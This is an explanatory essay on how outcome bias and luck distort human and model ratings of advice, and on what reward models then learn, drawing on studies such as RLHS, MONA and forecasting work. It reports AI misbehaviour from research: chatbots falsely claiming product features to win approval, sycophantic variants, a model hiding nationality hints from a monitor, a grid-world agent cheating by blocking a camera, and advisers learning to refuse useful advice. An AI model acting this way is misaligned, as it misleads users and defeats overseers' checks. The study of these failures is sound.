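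Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them, not because they distrusted the AI. Their finding that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice is more informative than the 45%, which is probably a large overestimate of how often people rejected correct advice. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people lose trust after an error, because participants received feedback on their accuracy only in the practice rounds.

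### What to log

An overseer can avoid this problem by recording what operators would have done without the advice and analysing only the cases where the advice differed. To distinguish between algorithm aversion, over-reliance and sensible caution, the overseer should log the following.

1. **The operator's own choice before seeing the advice.** If asking every time is too slow, ask in a random sample of cases.
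2. **The recommendation and what the operator did.** Include the stated reasons and odds, and record cases where the operator never opened the advice. Otherwise, someone who has stopped using the system will disappear from the data.
3. **Whether the advice was sound.** A reviewer who does not know the result should judge this from what the system could have known.
4. **The result and when the operator learned it.** If the advice contained a fault, note how obvious it was.
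5. **What the system would have recommended after the operator stopped using it.** Forecasts are easy to score later even if nobody used them. For other advice, the result of the option not taken may never be known.
6. **The same information for human advisers.** Without it, a drop in use after failures could be a reaction to failure in general.
7. **The stakes, and who would take the blame.** Operators may avoid the system in serious cases for reasons unrelated to its past errors.

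A single usage figure can hide opposite changes. Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, each disagree with the system 100 times before a failure and 100 times after it. In each period, the advice is sound in 80 of those cases and unsound in 20.

| | Sound advice followed | Unsound advice followed | All advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the failure | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88% |
| Ana, afterwards | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% |
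| Ben, afterwards | 56 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74% |

Both now follow the system 74% of the time. Ana has learned to spot bad advice and still accepts good advice. Ben rejects more good advice than before and accepts slightly more bad advice, so he shows both errors the overseer is looking for. Encouraging both of them to use the system more could undo Ana's improvement.

Chance decides who loses among operators who follow a recommendation like option B, with the correct odds. An overseer can therefore test whether bad luck itself drives operators away by comparing how often the winners and the losers follow the next sound recommendation. If 75% of the winners and 60% of the losers would follow it, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 300 operators, of whom about 180 would have lost.

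This comparison works only if the odds are accurate, since otherwise some loss of trust would be reasonable. To show algorithm aversion, the overseer would also need to find a larger gap for the AI than for human advisers.

The log should also cover what operators do after the next recommendation. Operators who ignore the system once after a loss miss little if they then return, but may lose the benefit of all its later advice if they never return. The overseer can record how long each operator takes to ask for advice again and count those who never do, including people who have closed their accounts or moved to another tool.

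## What ratings swayed by results teach a model

An operator who stops using a good system after an unlucky loss mainly harms their own later decisions, but a rater who marks the system down for the same loss can change the advice everyone receives, because the model learns from ratings.

The choice between options A and B shows what a model would learn. As before, A has an 80% chance of yielding 50 points (40 on average) and B has a 40% chance of yielding 150 (60 on average). The calculations on these options are derivations, not experimental findings. They assume that there are many raters, that all of them know how the advice turned out unless stated otherwise, and that training favours the advice with the highest predicted rating.

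### Approving whatever pays

Suppose raters press thumbs-up whenever the advice leads to a gain and thumbs-down whenever it doesn't. The reward model receives only the question and the advice, so its best prediction is the average approval, 0.80 for A and 0.40 for B. Training then pushes the model towards recommending A, which loses the client 20 points per choice on average.

The size of the payment doesn't affect this calculation. An option that paid a single point for certain would have an approval of 1.00 and beat both A and B. The model learns to pick the option most likely to pay, even if another pays more on average. That suits a client who must have 50 points by evening, but not one who wants the highest average.

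A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. If raters give one star when the advice earns no points, four stars when it earns 50 and five when it earns 150, A averages 3.4 stars and B averages 2.6. For the stars to be proportional to the points, raters would have to give only two and a third stars when the advice earns 50. A's average would then fall to about 2.1 while B's stayed at 2.6, but few people would give such a low score to advice that had just worked.

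### Comparing two results

Side-by-side rating seems to make the size of the payment count again, because a rater can see that 150 is more than 50. Suppose the results of A and B are independent and each rater prefers whichever option paid more. Raters then prefer B whenever it pays, which is 40% of the time. They prefer A when it pays and B does not, which is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. Both pay nothing in the other 12% of cases.

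A reward model fitted to these choices still scores A higher than B, even though every rater chose the larger payment every time. Leaving out ties, A wins about 55% of comparisons, which puts its score about 0.18 above B's under the Bradley–Terry formula. This happens because a comparison records which option won but not by how much. A always wins by only 50 points, while B wins by at least 100.

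Training can turn this narrow majority into a strong tendency to recommend A. The standard form of RLHF multiplies the model's odds of recommending A over B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model first recommended each option half the time and β is 0.1, it ends up recommending A about 86% of the time.

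*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides the general theory. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The result of a gamble fits this definition. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. A model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares instead recovers each answer's average rating.

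The two methods agree when the hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every answer. The gambles don't meet that condition, because A's result is either 10 points above its average or 40 below, while B's is either 90 above or 60 below.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. In the example, if B paid 51 points instead of 150, it would be worth only 20.4 on average and A would be the right recommendation. But raters who always choose the larger payment would make the same choices in both cases, so a method couldn't tell from their choices which option has the higher average.

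As a remedy, they propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 in the harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed. A developer might learn from a similar drop that luck is affecting ratings of advice.

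Acting on the warning is harder. Siththaranjan and colleagues made their model less likely to prefer harmful answers by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. The same method would tend to count against B, because B's results vary much more than A's.

### Ratings in proportion to the gain

If raters give numerical scores in proportion to the points gained, the average ratings are 40 for A and 60 for B, and the model learns the right lesson. Luck now only adds noise, though it adds a lot. The standard deviation of the result is 20 points for A and about 73 for B. With n ratings of each option, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

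√((20² + 73.5²) / n) ≈ 76 / √n.

It takes about 58 ratings of each option to bring the standard error of the 20-point gap down to 10 points, half the size of the gap. Each rating must also come from a separate draw of the outcome, because ratings of the same event share the same luck. Raters who ignored the results and used the stated odds would give 40 and 60 from the first rating.

In general, luck averages out when the rating is linear in what the client cares about, so that each extra point gained adds the same amount to the rating. Luck distorts the ranking when raters count only whether the advice succeeded, give large gains of different sizes nearly the same high rating, or subtract more for a failure than the client loses. Suppose raters score the points gained but subtract a further c points whenever the advice pays nothing. A then averages 40 − 0.2c and B averages 60 − 0.6c, so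 A ranks above B when c exceeds 50.

### When giving no advice scores best

A model can also avoid failure by not giving advice. Suppose a gain scores +1, a miss scores −1 and the reply "ask an expert" scores 0. Recommending A scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and recommending B scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If B is the only gamble on offer, the model learns to send the client to an expert, and a client who then does nothing misses out on 60 points on average.

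Under this scoring, advice beats a referral only if it succeeds more than half the time, however large the possible gain. If a miss scores −k, the chance of success must exceed k/(1 + k), so harsher penalties raise the threshold. At k = 4, the threshold is 80% and A only breaks even. At higher values of k, the model learns to refuse both options.

Referring a client to an expert is sometimes the best answer, for example when the expert has better information. The scoring is flawed because it always gives a referral 0, even when the referral makes the client miss a good bet.

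### How much bias it takes to change the ranking

Most raters probably don't judge by the result alone. They read the reasons, form an opinion and then lower the rating somewhat after a loss. Let d be the gap between their ratings after a win and after a loss, which the test with one message and two endings measures. Let f be the share of ratings that come from people who know the result. B fails 60% of the time and A fails 20% of the time, so the bias reduces B's average rating relative to A's by

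f × d × (0.6 − 0.2).

Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.36 points, on a scale from −3 to 3, in ratings of the physician's decision to operate. If raters of AI advice had the same bias and all knew the result, B would lose 0.54 points relative to A. The ranking would be wrong unless fair raters preferred B by more than that. If only one rater in ten knew the result, B would lose about 0.05 points.

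The formula assumes that a loss lowers both options' ratings equally and that the people who know the result are a random sample. If users came back mainly to complain, the bias would distort the ratings more. When two pieces of advice fail equally often, the bias lowers both averages by the same amount and doesn't change their order. The risk is greatest for sound advice that usually fails, such as a recommendation to try a cheap treatment that rarely works but helps a lot when it does.

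### People whose pay depends on ratings

No study found so far traces outcome bias from raters into a deployed model. Other faults in ratings can carry over, however. *RLHS* reports that when models were trained on simulated raters' immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while users' true utility fell. The closest evidence on outcome bias comes from three experiments, published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2023, in which people adapted to biased ratings.

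Students acted as clients or decision makers. Each client first chose between a safer and a riskier gamble with the same average payment. The decision maker learned which one the client had preferred, then chose from a similar pair of gambles on the client's behalf. Because the averages were equal, a good choice was one that matched the client's preference. The client then rated the decision maker from 1 to 7. Over 12 rounds, each decision maker worked for 12 different clients.

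In the first two experiments, clients saw the choice and its result. The ratings did not affect anyone's pay in the first experiment, but in the second, the decision makers' pay depended on how their average ratings ranked within their group. Some groups also saw a ranking of all the clients' results, which gave no information about whether a particular choice was good.

| | Ratings don't affect pay, own result only | Ratings don't affect pay, others' results shown | Ratings affect pay, own result only | Ratings affect pay, others' results shown |
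|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rating for a good result | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 2.64 |
| Extra rating for matching the client's wishes | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Choices that matched the client's wishes | 75.7% | 66.0% | 76.1% | 56.5% |

Even biased ratings improved decisions somewhat in the first experiment. Decision makers matched the client's wishes 75.7% of the time when they were rated by clients who saw only their own results, compared with 66.7% when they received no ratings. Those clients still gave higher ratings for good choices as well as for good results.

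When pay depended on ratings, clients rewarded good results far more than respect for their wishes. Showing others' results widened the ratings gap between good and bad results from 1.78 to 2.64 points, and the share of choices that matched the client's wishes fell from 76.1% to 56.5%. The fall was steepest among decision makers whose own taste for risk differed from the client's, from 70.2% to 38.6% when others' results were shown.

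The researchers tested whether the biased ratings caused this fall. They measured how much each rating rewarded a choice that matched the client's wishes or punished one that didn't, controlling for the result. This measure averaged 0.56 without the list and 0.18 with it. Decision makers were more likely to follow the client's wishes when the measure was higher. It accounted for part of the fall, but the list also had a separate effect. Decision makers saw the list too, and it may have changed how much risk they wanted to take. In the first experiment, matching choices fell by almost 10 percentage points even though the list did not make ratings more biased. The full drop from 76.1% to 56.5% therefore overstates the effect of outcome bias.

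In the third experiment, clients saw only the result and had to infer the choice. A payment near the middle of the range suggested the safer gamble, while a very high or very low payment suggested the riskier one. Clients gave higher ratings the more they received, whether they had wanted the safer gamble or the riskier one. If they were rating the choice, those who had wanted the safer gamble should have been happiest with a middling payment. Without the list, ratings averaged 2.47 for low payments, 4.58 for middling ones and 5.72 for high ones. Clients who had asked for safety thus tended to give their best ratings to results that suggested the decision maker had ignored their request.

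The instructions defined the scale only as running from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), so some clients may have been rating their satisfaction with the payment. Users who press a thumbs-up button get similarly little guidance on what to rate. But the decision makers were people who could guess what clients would reward and had their own preferences, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how quickly training would change a model.

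### Do raters judge rewards or decisions?

The derivations above depend on what raters respond to. Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences have studied a similar question, mostly in tasks with a series of moves. They usually assume that people prefer whichever series collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this assumption can favour bad decisions with lucky results, such as buying a lottery ticket. They propose that people instead prefer the series with less *regret*.

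Regret here is a technical term for the average value of the best available choice minus that of the choice made, both calculated before the outcome is known.

| Advice and result | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 50 | 20 |
| A fails | 0 | 20 |
| B pays | 150 | 0 |
| B fails | 0 | 0 |

Raters who judged by regret would prefer B even after it failed, and a reward model fitted to their choices would rank B first. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always reveals which choices are best, but preferences based on reward may not. In their example, a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and the alternative is a certain 0. People who always choose the larger reward rank a win first, the certain 0 second and a loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Their preferences therefore don't reveal that the gamble is a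 bad choice at 9 but a good one at 11.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, collecting rewards and penalties. They then analysed 1,812 choices by 50 people between pairs of short routes. The regret model predicted the choices better. It gave the route people chose a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the reward model and 50% for guessing (average errors of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69 on a logarithmic scale).

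The experiment shows that people consider where a route leads as well as the rewards along it. But it doesn't show that they forgive a good decision that fails, because the van's moves involved no luck. In the experiments on outcome bias, people marked down such decisions, which they would not do if they judged by regret alone. Real raters probably respond to both the decision and the result.

A follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), added luck in the form of tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Entering a tunnel was wise only when the van was far from the destination. Some participants were asked which path they preferred, and others were asked which path reflected "better decision-making". Asking about decision-making moved one measure of fit slightly towards the regret model and another slightly away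 from it. With only ten people per group, the test could easily have missed a useful effect.

Choosing a different formula for the reward model cannot determine what the ratings measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the main method of training language models from preferences can be derived from either the reward model or the regret model. So the same procedure will learn the quality of advice if raters judge decisions, but something closer to its success rate if they judge results.

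A developer who knows how raters depart from the ideal can try to correct for it. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested this with simulated users who followed prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities. A learning method that accounted for these habits chose better actions for the users than one that assumed they were maximising their average benefit. When the simulated users were maximising their average benefit, the simpler method did better. A correction helps only if it resembles the raters' actual bias, so a developer working with real raters has to measure their bias first.

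### Training on results without raters

Results can also train a model directly, without a rater. The clearest case is forecasting, where the model states the probability of an event and a formula scores the forecast once the answer is known. One common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so training rewards the negative of the score.

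If an event has a true probability q and the model forecasts p, the average reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The second term is luck, which the forecast can't change. The first term is highest when p equals q, so an honest forecast scores best on average. Formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules. For example, if B has a 40% chance of paying, a forecast of 40% scores −0.24 on average and a forecast of 0% scores −0.40. The forecast of 0% scores better in the 60% of cases when B fails, but its much lower scores in the other 40% outweigh that.

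A reward for being on the right side of 50% would lack this property. Forecasts of 40% and 0% would both count as correct when B failed, so the reward would not favour the honest one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) makes the same point in explaining why rewarding correctness alone does not penalise overconfidence.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events whose answers were already known. The model saw only information from before each event. They trained a separate version with each of five proper scoring rules and tested all five on 965 other questions. The table shows three of the five versions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

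| Training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| A score that puts most weight on forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecast of 28.5% for every question would score about 0.204. Training on single, partly random results clearly improved the forecasts. The choice of rule also mattered, although every rule rewards honesty in theory. But each version in the main comparison was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

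Other projects use the same kind of reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied it to a model with 14 billion parameters. In one version, a missing forecast scored −0.25, the same as a 50% forecast scores whatever the outcome. An honest forecast never does worse than that on average, so the model gains nothing by not forecasting, unlike the adviser that scored 0 for "ask an expert". *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions for eight consecutive days, and their accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards agents for a series of forecasts on the same question, made on successive dates.

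A proper rule can still go wrong if the training method alters the rewards. In these projects, the model typically makes several forecasts for each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A common version of the method also divides the scores by their spread within the group. Suppose half the forecasts for B are 40% and half are 0%. The 0% forecasts score better by 0.16 when B fails, and the 40% forecasts score better by 0.64 when B pays. Dividing by the spread makes these two gaps equal, so training pushes the model towards the false certainty of 0%, which wins more often. The raters who favoured A made the same mistake of counting wins and ignoring their size.

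Turtel and colleagues left out this division to keep the scoring rule's incentives intact. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on results can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. The division could be one cause, though the example doesn't show that it was in practice.

Advice is harder to score than a forecast, because a client who takes B may never learn how A would have turned out. The result also doesn't show whether the client wanted the highest average or a safe 50 points. A developer can still use results to train the adviser's stated odds, with a proper scoring rule, and ask raters only whether the recommendation follows from those odds and the client's goal.

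### When a model does the rating

Developers also use language models as raters, and these may be biased by where advice comes from. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted earlier experiments on people, including those of Dietvorst and colleagues. In mid-2024 they tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each model rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, from 1 to 100. All eight rated the human higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points.

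The models' choices, by contrast, favored the algorithm. Each model saw ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and had to bet on either the human or the algorithm. One was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The algorithm was the more accurate one in half the trials, so an unbiased judge would have bet on it about half the time. For predictions of students' performance, the models bet on it in about 70% of trials.

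Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude 4.5, and got different results. The average trust ratings were close to neutral, but all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. They were much better than the earlier models at betting on the more accurate source. Their bets still leaned towards the algorithm, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

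These tests measured trust in a source. They didn't test how models rate identical advice under different labels, or whether a bad result lowers a model's rating of advice with known odds. Toubia and colleagues found no significant outcome bias in their simulated raters, but they used one older model and one story. These biases changed direction within about 18 months, so a developer who uses a model as a rater should repeat the test with two endings and the comparison between human and AI labels whenever the model changes.

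## Choosing when to collect the rating

A developer can keep luck out of a rating by collecting it before anyone knows how the advice turned out. But a rater who hasn't seen the consequences has to guess them, and persuasive advice can make the guess too optimistic. Asking later corrects the guess but lets luck affect the rating. A third option is simulated hindsight, in which the rater sees a predicted result instead of the real one.

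| Time of rating | What the rater knows | Error it removes | Error it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | The advice and its reasons | Credit or blame for luck | Approval of advice that only sounds good |
| After the result | Also what happened | Approval of false promises that the result exposes | Outcome bias and hindsight bias |
| After a simulated result | Also what a model predicts would happen | Approval of false promises that the model sees through | The model's mistakes, and perhaps outcome bias |

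### Rewards before and after the result

Three experiments on financial decisions, published in *Theory and Decision* in 2021, show the effect of late rating when the rater already knows everything relevant. In the first, 134 students in the Netherlands worked in pairs. One student, the agent, decided how much of the other's 100 points to invest in a risky asset. The asset had a one in three chance of returning 3.5 times the amount invested and otherwise returned nothing, for an average gain of about 17%.

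The owner of the points, the principal, could then reward the agent with up to 100 points from a separate payment, so a failed investment did not leave the principal with less to give. Principals knew the odds and saw how much the agent had invested. In 34 pairs they set the reward before learning the result, and in 33 pairs afterwards. Each pair played five rounds, which gave principals a reason to encourage the kind of investment they wanted.

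| When principals set the reward | Average reward if the investment succeeded | Average reward if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the result | 18.72 | 18.94 |
| After learning the result | 28.78 | 10.54 |

Principals who knew the result gave lucky agents nearly three times as much as unlucky ones, while those who did not yet know it gave both almost the same. The average reward over all rounds was fairly close in the two groups, about 16.5 points among principals who knew the result and 18.9 among those who did not, so knowing the result mainly changed which agents got the points. Ismagilova and Ploner's experiment on delegating to an algorithm uses the same before-and-after design.

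Principals might only have been sharing a windfall, so the second experiment removed the money. In it, 297 people online imagined an adviser who put either $1,500 or $8,500 of their $10,000 into the same risky asset. Some read that the investment succeeded, some read that it failed, and the rest read nothing about the result. Everyone rated the decision from 1 to 7, and those who knew the result gave it a separate rating.

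People who learned that the decision had succeeded rated it much higher than people who knew no result. Learning of a failure lowered ratings by less, and for the smaller investment the drop was not statistically significant. Baron and Hershey's heart experiment and its replication could not separate these two effects. Here the larger error was giving too much credit to decisions that turned out well by luck, which a designer would miss by checking only sound advice that led to losses.

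The people who saw no result rated the small investment 4.39 on average and the large one 2.39, although the large one would gain about $1,417 on average and the small one only $250. They weren't wrong to dislike the risk, because nobody had told them to aim for the highest average gain. But a rating made before the result is known can be unaffected by luck and still reflect the rater's own taste for risk. If the client of an AI adviser wants the highest average gain, the raters have to know that.

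In the third experiment, 162 clients in Germany said what share of the money each of five strategy names meant to them, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth". Each client then asked an adviser for one of these strategies, and the adviser decided how much of €10 to invest. Clients saw their request, the amount invested and the result, and sent a message saying how satisfied they were with the investment decision.

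On a scale where zero is neutral, clients' satisfaction averaged 0.6 when the adviser had followed their request and lost, and 1.1 when the adviser had ignored it and won. After a win, whether the adviser had done as asked made no significant difference to satisfaction. Clients had to work out for themselves whether the amount fitted their request, so some may not have noticed a breach. Users who press thumbs-up after a good result are in the same position, and a model trained on their ratings could learn that ignoring instructions barely lowers its ratings as long as the advice turns out well.

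### Approval of advice that sounds good

The principals and clients in those experiments knew the true odds. People who use AI advice often know only what the adviser tells them about the odds, and in that case an early rating partly measures how pleasing or convincing the adviser is.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one chatbot that differed in their instructions. In a benchmark test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering one. Nearly 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three,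 though the finished emails did not differ significantly in quality.

The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show people marking down particular correct answers. Neither flattering version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one. The result is still a reason to be careful about training on immediate ratings, because choosing the highest-rated version would have meant rejecting the most reliable one.

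Feedback from real users supports this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, including more than 500,000 that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs or values, or in which they handed over personal decisions to Claude.

In a few cases, the conversation also showed what happened next. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written for them and immediately regretted it. But most users who acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed kept believing them. So a later rating corrects an early one only if the user recognises that something went wrong.

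Immediate reactions can also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users put them in a slightly better mood than one that avoided relationships. The advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and the users' long-term wellbeing did not improve. The experiment studied companionship, where there is no recommendation to check, so it is only indirect evidence about advice.

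### How simulated hindsight works

*RLHS* addresses this concern with a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The method is based on the idea that people who rate advice immediately are predicting its consequences, and that the advice has just influenced their predictions. An adviser can therefore raise its score by raising the rater's expectations. If the rater instead learns the consequences from a model that does not rely on the adviser's claims, exaggeration no longer raises the score.

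One of the three tasks is an online shop, where the method runs as follows.

1. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The shop's chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer can't.
2. The customer questions the chatbot, then buys one of the televisions or none.
3. A *world model*, a model that predicts consequences, reports whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
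4. The rater, who now knows both the conversation and its consequence, compares the service with that of a second shop.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on many such comparisons, either through a reward model or by direct preference optimisation.

During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the world model, and produced 11,000 comparisons for each task. The other two tasks were recommending restaurants and advising on online courses.

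The researchers measured what customers really gained with a score called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when a $1,438 television would do scores 0.77. The table gives results for the shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

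| Training method | When the simulated customer rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | After a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings pleased its customers but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, it said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with simulated results told the customer that none of the televisions met their requirements. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

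The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with help from a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. The participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and then rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
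| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the strongest argument against collecting ratings early. Human raters gave the two chatbots almost the same score, although one misled customers into buying products that most buyers returned. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with answers the researchers generated in advance, but the differences in the other three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

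This result doesn't involve luck, however. The television's resolution was fixed before the chatbot said anything, and the chatbot had access to it. The simulated result therefore gave the rater what Baron and Hershey call actor information, meaning facts the adviser already had, and it was right for the rating to change. The study supports collecting ratings later when an adviser may misstate facts that the rater can't see. It doesn't test honest advice that fails by chance. Raters could also have caught the false claim before seeing any result if they had been able to open the shop's product table.

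### One simulated result or many

Nobody seems to have tested whether simulated results bring outcome bias back, so what follows is reasoning from the two gambles.

If a world model simulates one result for each recommendation, it will simulate a loss for option B six times in ten. Raters would probably mark B down for a simulated loss much as they do for a real one, since most outcome bias experiments already use invented results in short stories.

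Outcome bias distorts the ranking more when more raters know a result, so simulated hindsight could make the distortion worse by showing every rater one. With ordinary feedback, few raters may know the result.

*RLHS* includes a proof that if the simulation runs far enough ahead, ratings come as close as one likes to those of someone who sees the whole future. The proof addresses short-sightedness but not luck, because someone who saw the whole of one future would still usually see B fail.

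A world model could instead simulate the same choice many times and show the rater how often each result occurred. Of 1,000 simulated clients who took B, for example, about 400 might receive 150 points and 600 nothing, for an average of 60. The same display for A would show an average of 40. No single loss stands out, and the rater can see that B's wins make up for its failures.

A few simulations would not be enough. The table shows how often A would have the higher simulated average, even though B is the better choice.

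| Simulated results for each option | Chance that A looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 20 | 11% |

Simulations of this kind are usually easy to repeat, so a designer can run hundreds, or calculate the averages directly if the odds are known. But when the odds are known, the display only repeats information already in the adviser's message, and the rating is in effect collected before the result. Simulation is more useful when raters would struggle to work out the consequences themselves, as they might with a plan to reorganise a warehouse.

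An experiment with AI judges fits that expectation. *Augur* (2026) gave four models 50 cases about product and policy changes, either with the title of the decision alone or with a simulation of how people would react. The simulation raised the share of correct judgements by 5.5 percentage points on average, just short of the 6-point threshold the researchers had set in advance for saying that it helped. The gain was largest in the cases where the title revealed the least.

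Predicted results can also make bad advice more convincing. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) studied this risk in a pilot, reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 121 people to accept or reject 12 loan applications with help from an AI that was wrong about four of them. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw the profit or loss it predicted from lending and from not lending.

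Participants followed the wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without the predictions and 70.9% of the time with them. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Overall accuracy was about 66% either way, partly because people who saw the predictions also tended to follow more of the correct advice. Most of the increase in over-reliance came from predicted losses, which led people to reject loans. The study is small, and its participants were making decisions rather than rating advice, but it illustrates a problem for simulated hindsight. The AI recommended whichever option it predicted would earn more, so its predictions always agreed with its recommendation and weren't independent evidence for it, even though they looked like it.

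Simulated results that rest on the adviser's own estimates would also mislead a rater if those estimates are wrong. If the adviser wrongly believes that B pays 40% of the time, the simulation will show B paying 40% of the time, however often it runs. A designer should therefore take the simulated odds from a separate source and score them against real results before raters rely on them.

The same model can sometimes serve as both adviser and world model without disastrous results. When *RLHS* did this with the shop's chatbot, true utility under the reward-model method was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger world model and −0.71 with immediate ratings. But the model had to predict simple features in a product list, and it is much easier to get odds wrong without anyone noticing.

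### Scoring each step by a forecast

An AI agent that carries out a plan takes many steps before any result appears. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives early steps credit for the rewards that come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose scoring each step by an overseer's forecast of its value instead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the score for a step is

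immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps later.

The overseer rates each step by looking ahead to its likely results, and training then leaves out every reward that comes after the step. This amounts to rating every step before its result is known. An overseer who knew the odds would give 60 points to a step that recommends B and 40 to one that recommends A, whatever happened next.

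Farquhar and colleagues say they leave results out to stop agents from learning plans that earn high scores in ways nobody intended, rather than to remove the influence of luck. In one of their experiments, a model summarised loan applications, omitting the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to notice, but it did not learn to do this with MONA.

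The researchers then made the overseer's approval depend on how well a fixed copy of the decision-making model did with each summary in a simulation, and the hidden hints came back. This is evidence against simulated hindsight for agents that act in several steps, since a simulation can reward a trick that no overseer would have approved in advance.

The two methods guard against different faults, as Farquhar and colleagues point out in discussing *RLHS*. MONA doesn't protect against a single answer that flatters or misleads. A model trained with it still gains by making the overseer believe that a step will turn out well, which is the fault that simulated hindsight corrected in the shop. Farquhar and colleagues would address this fault by helping overseers judge each step better, while still keeping results out of the score.

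If the rating leaves out results, an agent can't learn a good plan whose merit the overseer fails to see. The paper's example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo to play it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems that existed when the paper appeared, because the harm it prevents was still limited.

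How much performance is lost also depends on how good the forecasts are. Heath (2026) tested this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs. With perfect forecasts, the agent did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When a simple model learned to make the forecasts, the best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

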